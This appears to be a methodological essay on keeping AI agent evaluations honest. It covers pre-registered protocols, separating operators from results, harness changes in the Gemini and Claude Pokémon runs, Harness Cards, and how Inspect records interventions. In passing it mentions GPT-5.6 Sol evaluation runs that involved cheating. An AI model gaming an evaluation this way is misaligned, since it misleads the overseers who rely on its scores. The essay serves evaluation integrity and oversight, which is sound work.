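| Trigger | The machine has not responded to the health monitor for five minutes |
| Infrastructure failure | A fault in the servers, network, harness or model provider that halts the run and that the agent did not cause |
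| Reruns | If no checkpoint works, one rerun at the end of the order. The original run stays in the record |
| Stopping rule | A run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. The evaluation ends after all planned runs and permitted reruns |
| People | Two named engineers may restore runs. They can see the state of the machines but not the transcript or the score |

The definition of an infrastructure failure is the hardest item to write. Suppose an agent fills the disk with its log files and the machine halts. Under the rule in the table, this is the agent's failure because the agent caused it. Another team could reasonably decide that the harness should have limited disk use, and count the halt as an infrastructure failure. Either rule works if the team adopts it before the run and applies it to successful runs as well as failed ones.

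The protocol can also state how many infrastructure failures would prompt an investigation. The EMA guideline recommends setting acceptable ranges in advance for the main risks to a trial, and looking for a systematic problem if the trial goes outside them. A team evaluating agents might decide to investigate if infrastructure failures end more than 10% of runs, or if they mainly affect one model.

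Triggers for intervention should be events that a program can detect. A trigger such as "when the agent seems stuck" leaves the decision to someone who has read the transcript. If the team wants to help stuck agents, it can have the harness send a standard message after five identical failed submissions, which makes the help part of the system under test.

The rule for ending the whole evaluation matters because early results vary a lot. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40%, and the team plans 20 runs but will stop after ten if at least six have succeeded. The team will stop early about one time in six, and the average success rate it reports in those cases will be 64%. The average across all such evaluations is 42%, so the overall bias is small, but the evaluations that stop early overstate the success rate by an average of 24 percentage points.

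The FDA advises sponsors to make protocols flexible enough that nobody needs to depart from them deliberately. For agent evaluations, this means writing down in advance how operators will respond to likely faults, such as expired access keys and provider outages. But a rule that operators "may intervene as needed" is too flexible to be useful, because no intervention could violate it.

Some changes will still be unplanned. Under ICH E3, the 1996 guideline that the 2013 answers clarify, trial reports should describe any change made after the start, whether or not it became a formal amendment. In the FDA's published version, the description covers when and why the change was made, who was responsible, how they decided, and what data were available to whom at the time. Teams evaluating agents should copy the last item in particular, because it lets readers judge whether the change could have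 favoured promising runs.

### Separating the decision from the interest in the result

Clinical trials have a similar problem with people who see results early. Someone has to check during the trial whether a drug is harming patients, but doctors and sponsors who know the interim results might treat patients differently or change the trial to favor the drug. Many sponsors therefore appoint an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the results at intervals and recommends continuing, modifying or stopping the trial. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that such committees are often the only group that sees results broken down by treatment during the trial. The EMA guideline calls for members with relevant expertise and managed conflicts of interest, written operating procedures, and a record of decisions. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which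 was still a draft in July 2026, is meant to help sponsors decide when a trial needs a committee.

Trials can also use an adaptive design, in which investigators plan in advance how interim results will alter the trial, for example by dropping the less promising of two doses. Citeline's *Data Monitoring Committees Can Support Certain Adaptive Design Trials, US FDA Says* reports that the FDA suggested in its draft that monitoring committees handle only fairly simple adaptations, leaving complex ones to a separate independent body. In dose titration, a familiar adaptation for individual patients, a doctor raises the dose at intervals until the patient cannot tolerate more or reaches a set goal. An agent protocol could similarly double the token budget whenever an agent runs out, up to a fixed maximum. The budget would then adjust to how the run is going without being influenced by an operator's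 hopes for it.

A small agent team can separate these roles without a formal committee. The engineer on call sees a dashboard with disk space, error codes and whether the machines respond, but not the agent's work. Cases that the rules do not cover go to a colleague from another project, who sees the error log but not the score and writes down the reason for the decision. Anyone who settles disputed scores should not know which model produced the work. The EMA guideline similarly recommends that committees judging patients' outcomes not know who received which treatment, even in trials where everyone else does.

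This separation has limits. Nobody can write a useful hint without reading the transcript, so a run with an improvised hint has to count as assisted. Someone may also need to read transcripts live to catch dangerous behaviour. The team can let that person stop a run but not help or restart it. A colleague from another project may still own shares in the company or want its new model to look good, so an outsider is a better choice when the result will support a major public claim.

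### A frozen pipeline

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built many of these rules into software for *Beyond End-to-End Success*, a study of why agents fail at long computer-security tasks. Interventions were the subject of the experiment. They created 92 versions of one task and planned three runs on each, or 276 runs per model: one with a useful hint, one with an irrelevant message of the same length (the placebo), and one with no message. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first and then Gemini 3.7 Flash.

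Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The team writes a manifest, which is a file that lists every planned run with its task version, model, provider settings, limits, type of message and trigger.
2. A program generates the order of the runs and stores it. During the experiment, the software that launches the agents takes the next eligible run in this order, so nobody chooses what to run next.
3. The pipeline computes digests of the harness configuration and the messages. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If a digest no longer matches, the altered version cannot run under the same experiment name.
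4. The plan goes through a review, which checks that the three runs on each task version match, that the triggers are consistent, and that the order and digests are intact. The team then records the final manifest and the exact revision of the source code in a separate approval file. The software checks both before it starts a formal run.
5. Every run leaves entries in an append-only ledger, where new entries never overwrite old ones. The entries cover preparation, execution, completion or failure, and evaluation. If a batch of runs is interrupted, the software uses the ledger to resume in the original order.
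6. A run that suffers an infrastructure failure stays in the ledger under that label. The team does not silently rerun or replace it.

A run could use at most 90 commands and 120 model turns, and it ended after 12 consecutive errors in the format of the agent's commands. Commands timed out after 30 seconds and requests to the provider after 60, with at most two retries. Messages arrived after the agent's second completed command, whether or not the run was going well. Shao and colleagues had frozen the design, so they could not quietly rewrite the hint when it helped the older model and hindered the newer one.

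They do not say who approved the plan. If the same people wrote and approved it, the review could catch mistakes but would not protect against bias from their shared interest in the result.

In the first study, seven of the 276 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash crashed with the same fault in the software that executes commands. Five were placebo runs, two had no message, and none had the hint. The protocol required a run to reach the point where the message was due, but it did not cover runs cut short by an infrastructure failure. Counting the crashed runs as failures would have made the placebo look worse and the hint look better.

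Before examining the outcomes, Shao and colleagues documented a clarification that excluded the crashed runs, which left 87 pairs of hint and placebo runs. They reported this as a change to the original rule. They also repeated the test twice, assuming first that all five missing placebo runs would have reached the milestone under study and then that none would have. The conclusion held both times. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, they wrote the exclusion into the protocol in advance and lost only one pair.

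The team handled the gap well, and the two extreme calculations were the most valuable part. Readers have only the team's word that it had not seen the outcomes, and the crashes may not have been random. If a crash were equally likely in all three types of run, there would be only about a 6% chance that none of the seven occurred in a hint run. Agents without the hint may have behaved in ways that triggered the fault more often. The calculations resolve both concerns for this comparison because they cover every possible outcome of the missing runs.

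The policy of not replacing failed runs suits short runs better than long ones. Shao and colleagues lost 2.5% of their runs under this policy in the first study and about 1% in the second. If there were a 1% chance each hour of a fault that halts the run, evaluators following the same policy would lose 21% of 24-hour runs and 97% of two-week runs. Long evaluations need a rule for restoring checkpoints, and the ledger should record every use of it.

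### Where the clinical comparison fails

Operators can do something doctors cannot do with a patient, which is to restore a checkpoint and continue from it many times, with a hint in half of the copies, to measure the hint's effect. But the same ability makes it easy to select results. A patient who joins a trial leaves consent forms and medical records behind, while a team can start fifty runs on its own servers and delete forty-nine. Unlike a clinical protocol, an agent protocol therefore needs to require a separate entry in the record for every start, restart and copy made from a checkpoint.

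AI developers often evaluate a model that is still in training, in a harness that engineers change every week, whereas drug companies usually settle what is in a pill before a large trial. Developers can freeze a snapshot, but it may be out of date by the time a long evaluation ends. The result applies to the snapshot, so the developer has to explain how the released product differs.

Much of clinical regulation exists to protect patients, so doctors must treat a participant whose condition worsens, even if this affects the data. Operators can let an agent fail, so a protocol can forbid rescues that would only save money or time. But operators must still protect other people, which may require stopping a run immediately, as when OpenAI shut down its training environments in July. An evaluation protocol should allow anyone on the team to stop a run that threatens outside systems, and state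 beforehand how such a run will count.

Clinical trials also have inspectors. Under the EMA guideline, regulators can examine records and facilities at the hospital and the sponsor. The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then make undetected changes. FDA reviewers may consider the number and types of deviations when they judge a trial. In an agent evaluation, one company may build the agent, write the protocol, operate the runs and keep the only copy of the records, usually with no inspector. That company could write its protocol after the runs and backdate it. Sending a copy of the protocol to an outsider before the first run would make this much harder.

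### A lighter rule for exploratory work

Under a strict protocol, reviews take time, and a frozen harness keeps its known bugs until the evaluation ends. A team still finding out whether a task works at all would gain little from reviews or a freeze. The EMA guideline itself recommends measures in proportion to the risks of each trial.

Shao and colleagues ran exploratory tests before fixing their design. Their first intervention reminded the agent of a piece of information late in the task, but both runs reached that point in only two of five pairs. They moved the intervention earlier, changed its content and tried it in 15 exploratory runs. They used the results to finalise the design and choose the number of formal runs, and excluded these exploratory runs from the final analysis.

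Other teams could adopt a short rule for exploratory runs:

- Before each run, write down the date, the model, the harness revision and the word "exploratory".
- Intervene freely, and describe each intervention in a sentence.
- Keep the records of every run, including abandoned ones.
- Do not publish a success rate from these runs as a measure of capability. To publish one, write a full protocol and start new runs.

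A team has to label each run as exploratory or formal before it starts. Otherwise the team could label its failures exploratory and its successes formal, and an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would have a perfect formal record.

Some runs, such as MatHarness's two-week catalysis project, are too expensive to repeat formally. A team can publish such a run as a case study with a complete log of interventions. The case study can show that the agent and its operators achieved the result once, but not how often they would succeed.

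## Changing the harness during a run

If a run lasts for weeks and the agent keeps failing for lack of a tool, the developer may prefer to add the tool and let the run continue. This is harder to report than a pause, which leaves the system unchanged. Changing the harness means that two versions of the system each did part of the run, so the result doesn't measure either version alone. The developer has usually also designed the change after seeing the agent fail at this task, which fits the new harness to the test.

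### Gemini Plays Pokémon

On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began livestreaming Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. In this role-playing game from the 1990s, the player explores a large map, trains creatures for battle and solves puzzles. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Zhang aimed to develop a harness in public during the first run, and he modified it as difficulties arose.

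The model struggled to read the game's screen, so the harness converted information from the game's memory into text, including a map of the areas explored so far. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini criticised the agent's play. Two more instances served as tools, one for planning routes through mazes and the other for solving puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches.

The developer added both tools where the agent was having trouble. The LessWrong post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* dates the route planner to April 14 and credits it with getting the agent through a maze in the Rocket Hideout, an enemy base. The boulder tool came later, in a cave called Victory Road. The agent had solved two of the cave's four boulder puzzles by itself and was making slow progress on the others.

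The agent finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reported that the agent had played "with some light developer intervention, but mostly on its own".

Some viewers called the interventions cheating. The developer answered them on the project's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). He wrote that he had made occasional interventions to improve the agent's general reasoning and decisions, but "never specific hints", and had given no walkthroughs or instructions for particular areas. The one exception he named was telling the agent to talk to an enemy, a Rocket Grunt, twice to get the key to a lift. The game requires the second conversation because of a bug, which its makers fixed in a later version. He also asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

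The list of exceptions may be incomplete. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that he also told the agent to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve the maze there. This instruction was specific to one location, though it seems not to have helped, since the agent left the floor anyway.

The distinction between general improvements and specific hints is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the agent had help. The boulder tool contained the rules of the puzzles and no solutions, but the developer built it for a type of puzzle that occurs in only a few places, while the agent was stuck in one of them. Under the definitions used for evaluations, both the tool and the message about the Rocket Grunt were interventions that could have helped the agent, so the first run was an assisted success.

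It is also hard to tell how much a change like this helped. Suppose an agent has the same chance of getting past an obstacle each hour, and needs 10 hours on average. One run is still stuck after 20 hours, so the developer adds a tool that has no effect. The agent has a 63% chance (1 − e^(−1)) of getting past the obstacle within the next 10 hours anyway, and if it does, an observer would probably credit the tool.

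Agents do sometimes escape this way. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes a similar project in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks in one building because it ignored a key card on the floor. Then, on a trip much like many earlier ones, it picked up the card for no apparent reason. If a developer had changed the prompt the day before, the change would have looked like the cause.

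### The second Gemini run

The developer started a second run on May 17, this time with no planned changes. On May 22 he reset it to start alongside a new Claude run. He wiped the agent's memory and ruled out further interventions unless the agent became "hard-stuck due to a system limitation", which he said might take weeks to establish. In that case he would improve the harness and restart the run from the beginning.

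This is a good rule because it prevents a repaired run from passing as an unaided one, but the developer did not define "hard-stuck" precisely in advance. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* is also unclear about what changed at the reset. It mentions "minor harness improvements" but also states that there were no changes to prompts or tooling. Both statements could be true if the improvements were in another part of the software, but a reader would need a list of the changes to know.

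The record should also include the abandoned run of May 17. The stated reason for ending it was unrelated to how well the agent was playing, so the restart was harmless, but readers can judge that only if they know it happened.

*Gemini 2.5* compares the two completed runs:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Experimental, March 25 | Preview, May 6 |
| Harness | Changed during the run | Final version throughout |
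| Prompt | No instruction to ignore what it knew | Play as a newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game |
| Attempts needed in the Safari Zone, an area with a step limit | 17 | 5 |
| Seafoam Islands, a hard optional area | Skipped | Completed |
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |

The second run took half as long as the first, but this does not measure the value of the finished harness, because the model and the prompt changed too. The new prompt told the agent to disregard its memories, which seems to have prevented some errors like one in the first run, where the agent spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game. According to the report, the instruction may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge.

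The second run shows that the system could finish the game without further changes, at least once. It is weaker evidence of how the system would perform on games the developer had not watched the agent play, because he had built the harness around this one.

### Changing the harness between models

David Hershey of Anthropic, who runs Claude Plays Pokémon, instead changes the harness when a new model starts a new run, and keeps notes on what he changed. Levine, writing on LessWrong, quotes the notes for Claude Opus 4.5. In one change, Hershey stopped the navigation tool from routing the player over tiles that spin or teleport, because the model had no way of noticing it was about to hit one.

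Notes like these let readers describe each run as one model with one harness, but not separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, where they could not reliably recognise the switches for the boulders. For Opus 4.7, Hershey had added tools for zooming in on the screen and for storing screenshots. The agent could also press more buttons in a single step, so its step count is hard to compare with those of earlier models.

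*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* concludes that the zoom tool was probably a response to the trouble in Victory Road, but that Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. Hershey had also removed some aids, including a second Claude that criticised the agent's play. The better model therefore probably contributed a lot to the win. To confirm this, someone would have to run an older model with the new harness, and the post's author knows of no such run.

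The PokéAgent Challenge avoids the problem by giving several models the same harness. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argue in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that earlier Pokémon demonstrations made it impossible to tell whether a success came from the model, the harness or assumptions built into the software. Their speedrunning test covers the opening of another game, Pokémon Emerald, up to the first major opponent. It has 15 fixed milestones, and an agent's score depends on how many it reaches and how quickly.

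With the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Without any harness, leading models made practically no progress. Runs of the same model with the same harness also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Luck may average out more over a full game than over its opening, but this variation is still a reason not to conclude much from a twofold difference between two Gemini runs.

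### How far the harness moves a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, measured the effect on ordinary programming tasks. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, and ran three models with three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries and no checks. The improved one compressed old context, simplified the tools and retried failed commands. The full one also had the agent check its work, looked for loops, and could roll back up to three checkpoints. Each score is the average success rate of two runs on all 100 tasks:

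| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average across models. A different model ranked first under each harness.

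The changes in ranking are weak evidence, since first place depended on one to five successes out of 200 attempts. The ratio of 7.8 also partly reflects the experiment's design, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses that differed a lot. They do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. The gain from the minimal to the full harness is more convincing because it was large for all three models and appeared in both runs.

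Harness effects can also be small. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither commercial harness seemed to outperform METR's default ones, at least for the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This may be because mature harnesses share the features that matter most. A mid-run change that adds a missing feature, as the boulder tool did, is more like moving from a minimal harness to a full one than switching between mature ones.

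If a team switched GLM-5.1 from the minimal to the full harness halfway through the 100 tasks, the model would score about 59%, which is not its success rate on either harness. A reader comparing that score with GPT-5.4's 55% on the minimal harness would think GLM-5.1 is the better model, although it scored lower than GPT-5.4 on that harness.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a Harness Card, which describes the harness in seven layers. The examples in the right-hand column describe their full harness.

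| Layer | What the card should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Available tools, their descriptions, how errors appear | Only tools relevant to the task, errors in a fixed format |
| Context | Maximum length, compression, retrieval, lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved passages |
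| Scheduling | Retries, stopping, delegation, rollback | Three attempts, rollback of up to three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs, transcripts and saved checkpoints | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's output | Self-checks, validation of output, loop detection |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, points where a human must approve | List of permitted tools |

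The card describes a fixed harness. If the harness changes during a run, the team should publish a card for the starting version and a list of later changes. Each entry should include the step at which the change took effect, the layer it affected, the old and new settings, and what the developer had seen before making it. For the boulder tool, the team would record that the developer added it in the Tool layer after two of four puzzles because progress on the third and fourth was slow.

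### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents now change their own prompts and tools while they work. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the harness changes that the developer of Gemini Plays Pokémon, one of the paper's two lead authors, had made by hand. The agent starts with little more than screenshots, a text map of its surroundings and the game's buttons. At fixed intervals, a component called the Refiner reads the recent transcript and looks for failures such as navigation loops. It then edits the system prompt, the specialised sub-agents, the reusable skills and the memory, and the game continues from the same point. The Refiner is the same model as the agent, with different instructions.

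On Pokémon Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro with this system reached all the test's milestones at a median cost of $130, compared with 98% for $215 with the minimal harness. The much weaker Flash-Lite model reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal harness and at most 13% when it could rewrite the harness. A model therefore has to be fairly capable before its own changes to the harness help it.

The Refiner's edits are part of the agent's performance, like rollbacks that an agent orders itself. The operator sets the starting harness, the Refiner's instructions and the interval between edits. If a person rewrites those instructions during the run, deletes a bad skill or triggers an extra round of edits, that is an intervention.

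A harness change should be attributed to whoever decided on it, even if the model wrote the text. *Gemini 2.5* notes that Gemini itself wrote most of the prompts for the route planner and the boulder tool. Adding those tools was still the developer's intervention, because he decided the agent needed them.

An agent's own changes to the harness can also do damage, and operators should leave the agent to deal with the consequences. During a run of Pokémon Yellow Legacy in August 2025, the agent tried to fly to a power plant, which the game does not allow. It deleted a working menu tool, wrote a new one and then called it in the wrong format, so the harness ignored the call and moved the cursor down. The agent believed the tool was working. It was stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, until it had scrolled through every destination and concluded that the plant was not among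 them. If an operator had corrected the format after an hour, the run would have been faster, but readers could not have known that the agent would recover by itself.

A self-modifying agent may produce too many harness versions to report on each one separately. In the Yellow Legacy run, for example, the harness kept changing throughout. The team can instead treat the starting harness and the rule for editing it as the system under test, and have the software save every edit.

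Starting a run with the harness from an earlier one needs to be disclosed separately. In two of their variants, Karten and colleagues loaded the skills, sub-agents and memory from a successful earlier run, then froze the harness in one and kept editing it in the other. The agent had written the material, but the experimenters chose which run to take it from. The new run's cost and step count also exclude those of the earlier run, so a fair comparison with an agent that starts from nothing should include both runs.

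### Continue, restart or confirm

A developer who wants to change the harness during a run can continue the run and report the results separately for each version, restart from zero with the new harness, or finish developing the harness and then do a fresh confirmatory run. The choice depends mainly on what the developer wants to claim.

1. If the aim is to learn what the agent needs, or to show that the agent and its developers reached a goal together, continue and report by segment.
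2. If the aim is to show what a fixed system can do, and the run has only just begun, restart from zero.
3. If the aim is to show what a fixed system can do, but more changes are likely, continue as a development run. Freeze the harness when the changes stop, and then start a confirmatory run.
4. If a confirmatory run is too expensive, publish the segments as a case study and make no claim about unaided success.

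Continuing a run after changing the harness keeps the work already done and lets the developer find problems that appear only late in a task. The report should give each segment's harness version, start and end, running time, milestones reached and reason for the next change. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent operating a mass spectrometer for about eight hours, and its complete public transcript is a good model for the underlying record. The transcript has timestamps on every message and coloured flags in the margin for human interventions, an equipment fault and three recalibrations, so a reader can find the stretches between interventions without relying on a summary.

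The drawback is that later segments inherit the results of earlier ones. When the operator added the boulder tool, the agent already had a team of trained creatures and had solved half the puzzles. Its progress after that does not show that it could have reached that point using the final harness from the start.

Restarting after a harness change gives a run that uses only one version. This loses little time in the first hours, but restarting after every change can take much longer than continuing. Suppose a task has ten obstacles, the last of them at the very end, and the agent needs 10 hours to get from each to the next. Each obstacle requires a harness change that the developer discovers only when the agent reaches that obstacle. Restarting every time takes 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 hours to find all ten changes, and the successful run takes another 100. Continuing through all ten changes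 takes 100 hours, and a fresh run with the final harness takes another 100. Restarts also give the agent extra attempts, so the report has to state how many there were.

A fresh confirmatory run therefore suits most long tasks whose harness is still being developed. In the Pokémon project, this run added 406.5 hours to the 813 hours of the first. The main limitation of a confirmatory run is that the developer has fitted the harness to the task. A team with several tasks can develop the harness on some and confirm it on the others, which also tests whether the changes help more generally.

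The team should decide in advance how many confirmatory runs to do and report all of them, including failures. One success in one run is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Three successes in three runs raise that lower limit to about 37%. If a confirmatory run fails and the developer changes the harness again, that run becomes part of development, and the confirmation has to start over.

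## Recording each intervention as it happens

A team can report its restarts, rollbacks and harness changes accurately only if someone recorded them at the time. Clinical trials and drug factories keep an audit trail for this purpose, a time-stamped record of who changed what and why, along with the earlier values. Evaluation software records some of this automatically, and operators have to add the rest.

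### Audit trails in medicine

The main US rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which covers electronic records that companies keep under FDA requirements. The eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires companies to use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. A closed system is one where the people responsible for the records control who has access. The trail records when operators create, modify or delete a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier information. Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record, and the FDA can inspect and copy it. Other clauses limit access to authorised people and hold individuals responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures.

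The US clause does not require a reason for each change, but its European counterpart does. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, the part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) that covers computer systems in drug manufacturing, manufacturers should document why they changed or deleted relevant data.

Annex 11 is being revised. The EU and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft on July 7, 2025, with comments due by October 7, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the drafting group had classified about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer of 2026. The 2011 version was still current in May 2026, so teams that cite the annex should state which version they mean.

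TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11* (2026) describes the annex's core concern as the five ALCOA principles for data. They translate to agent evaluations as follows:

- **Attributable:** the entry names the person who intervened, or the tool and the person who set it up.
- **Legible:** someone outside the team can understand the entry without knowing the team's nicknames for its servers.
- **Contemporaneous:** the operator writes the entry at the time of the intervention.
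- **Original:** the first version of the entry survives later corrections, and so does the transcript of any work that a rollback discarded.
- **Accurate:** the entry contains the exact message or command, because a summary can leave out the part that helped.

Buta writes in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* that many companies reduce the US rule to logging who changed what and when. He considers this inadequate for medical records. It would be worse for agent runs, where the log might not show whether an operator did a restore because of an alarm or because of reading the transcript.

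### A complete entry

The table lists the fields an entry needs and fills them in for an imaginary rollback. The protocol is the earlier example, which allows 24 hours and 50 million tokens per run and lets operators restore the latest checkpoint only after an infrastructure failure. The run started at 09:00 on June 2 and saved a checkpoint about once an hour.

| Field | What to record | Example |
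|---|---|---|
| Entry | Number, author, time of writing | Entry 14, A. Novak, June 3, 03:36 |
| Run and checkpoint | Identifiers of the run, the checkpoint and the new branch | Task 3, run 2. Checkpoint 17, saved at 02:05. Branch B starts here |
| Time | When the problem began and when the operator acted | Machine halted at 03:02. Run resumed at 03:31 |
| Operator | Person and account, or tool and owner | A. Novak, on-call engineer, personal account |
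| Trigger | The event, and the rule that applies | Five minutes without a response to the health monitor. Restore rule for infrastructure failures |
| What the operator had seen | Dashboards, transcript, files, scores | Machine dashboard only |
| Exact content | The command, message or file change, word for word | Restore command for checkpoint 17, attached. No message to the agent, no file edits |
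| State before and after | Digests of the files and context, harness version | Disk image of the halted machine saved. Restored files match the digest of checkpoint 17. Harness unchanged |
| Work discarded | Time, tokens, location of the discarded branch | 57 minutes and 1.9 million tokens. Branch A archived |
| Clock and budget | Values before and after, treatment of the outage | Clock set back from 18 h 2 min to 17 h 5 min, tokens from 23.3 to 21.4 million. The 29-minute outage does not count |
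| Protocol status | Permitted, or a deviation | Permitted |

The clock and budget field shows that the agent got the discarded time back. It had 6 hours 55 minutes left after the rollback, so it could work for 24 hours 57 minutes in total. If the engineer had left the clock at 18 hours 2 minutes, the agent would have had 5 hours 58 minutes left. Returning the time is fair after a power cut, but after a mistake by the agent it is extra help on top of the rollback.

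At 08:40, while the run is still going, a colleague reads the machine's system logs and finds that the agent's own program filled the disk with log files. The protocol counts such a halt as the agent's failure. In entry 15, the colleague changes the status of entry 14 from "permitted" to "important deviation", gives the evidence, and states that they have not seen the score. The text of entry 14 stays as Novak wrote it. A reader can see that she followed the rule as she understood it, and that the team reclassified the rollback before it knew how the run would end.

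A typical one-line note, by contrast, might read, "Disk issue overnight, restored from checkpoint, all fine now." A reader would assume that the equipment had failed, but couldn't tell which run was affected, who acted, how much work the agent lost, or whether it got extra time. "All fine now" also suggests that the author wrote the note after seeing how the run was going.

A full entry need not take long to write, because software can fill in the identifiers, times, digests and token counts. The operator has to supply the trigger, the reason and what they had seen, and the restore command can prompt for these before it runs. If an agent is endangering outside systems, the operator should stop it first and write the entry immediately afterwards, so the entry has separate fields for the time of the intervention and the time of writing.

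### What Inspect records

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For each evaluation of a task, it writes a log file containing the transcripts and scores of the runs. The table compares what its documentation describes with what a complete entry needs.

| Intervention | What Inspect records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No log entry described | Everything |
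| Restart from the beginning | Errors from earlier attempts | Most of the abandoned attempt, who restarted it and why |
| Restore after a crash | Events from before the checkpoint, labelled as a prior run | Who restored it and why, most of the work after the checkpoint |
| Rollback after a mistake | Looks like any other cancelled and restarted run | The mistake, who ordered the rollback and why |
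| Message to the agent | Full text, labelled as the operator's | Name and reason |
| Edit to files or environment | Nothing, if the operator works outside Inspect | Everything |
| Harness change | Changed settings with old and new values, and the code version at launch | Changes to code during the run |
| Extra time or budget | Old and new limits, author, time, optional reason | What the operator had seen |
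| Early stop | An event labelled as the operator's | Name and reason |
| Score override | Earlier scores, author, reason | Changes made directly to the log file |
| Choice among finished runs | A log for each evaluation | Logs that someone deleted or left out |

Inspect records changes to settings and scores better than it records other interventions. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes commands for changing an evaluation while it is running. If an operator raises a token limit, the new limit applies even to runs already in progress, and the log records the old and new values, the author and the time. Operators can leave out the reason for a change, so a team should require one and have operators add what they had seen.

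UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two commands for editing scores. "Exclude" removes a run from the results, and "zero" gives it the score of an agent that does nothing. Both record who made the change and why, and both keep the earlier score. They would suit cases like the GPT-5.6 Sol runs that involved cheating.

The score history has gaps. Both commands rewrite the log file in place, and if someone later retries a run that ended in an error, the new result replaces the exclusion. Marking a run as invalid requires an author, but UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* shows that reversing this requires neither an author nor a reason. The examples in UK AISI's *Log Files* show that anyone with write access can load a log, change it and save it again, so a history of edits exists only if people use the editing functions. Teams should copy each original log to a place where the operators cannot change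 it.

Messages to the agent are easy to find because the transcript labels them as coming from the operator, according to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*. The transcript also records interruptions. But the server that accepts the messages has no built-in authentication. If the team opens it to a network, anyone who can reach it can direct the agent, and their messages would also be labeled as the operator's.

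### Interventions that look like something else

In Inspect, an operator's pause can end a run and leave only an ordinary time-limit result. A normal pause lets runs in progress finish, but an operator can also hold them at their next request to the model. The wall-clock limit keeps running during the hold, so a run held too long will time out. UK AISI states that Inspect keeps the pause only in memory, so the team has to record it separately.

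Operators can also cancel a single command that has hung. The agent then receives the same message as for a normal timeout and continues. This would have been convenient for the four blocked processes in the AgentRewind experiments. But the agent's later decisions would be based on a timeout that a person had triggered, and someone reading the conversation could easily mistake it for the harness's own time limit.

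An operator using Inspect can roll back an agent's serious mistake by cancelling the run without scoring it and then requeuing it. If checkpoints are on, the run resumes from the latest one, which may predate the mistake. The final log records the new outcome. For the earlier attempt, the retry record keeps only the error and the events from the last model call onward, so most of the discarded work could be missing. UK AISI offers requeuing for temporary faults such as a provider outage. Inspect does not allow a completed run to be requeued, but an operator can get around this restriction by cancelling the run before it completes.

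According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, a rollback in Inspect also resets the token and time counts to their values at the checkpoint, so the agent regains the budget it had used since then. Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens by default, so a rollback can return roughly that many. It restores only selected directories, by default the user's home directory, and loses any programs that were running. The restored environment may therefore differ from the one the agent had at the checkpoint, so an entry for an Inspect rollback should list the restored directories and any lost programs.

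The meaning of an Inspect log can depend on the version of Inspect that produced it. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an October 25 fix for a fault that changed logged model inputs and outputs when an agent later edited a message. An October 31 fix made automatic retries after errors resume from the latest checkpoint, so the same retry setting can restart an attempt in one version and continue it in another. Inspect logs include package versions, so readers can check which version was used.

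### Hawk and Vivaria

METR runs evaluations with Hawk, which is built on Inspect and has the same gaps. METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* explains how an operator, or an AI agent acting for one, can watch a run, send messages, approve commands and cancel work. METR also supplies an example script that approves every request. An entry therefore needs to state whether an approval came from an expert who read the command or from a program that might have approved it automatically without reading it.

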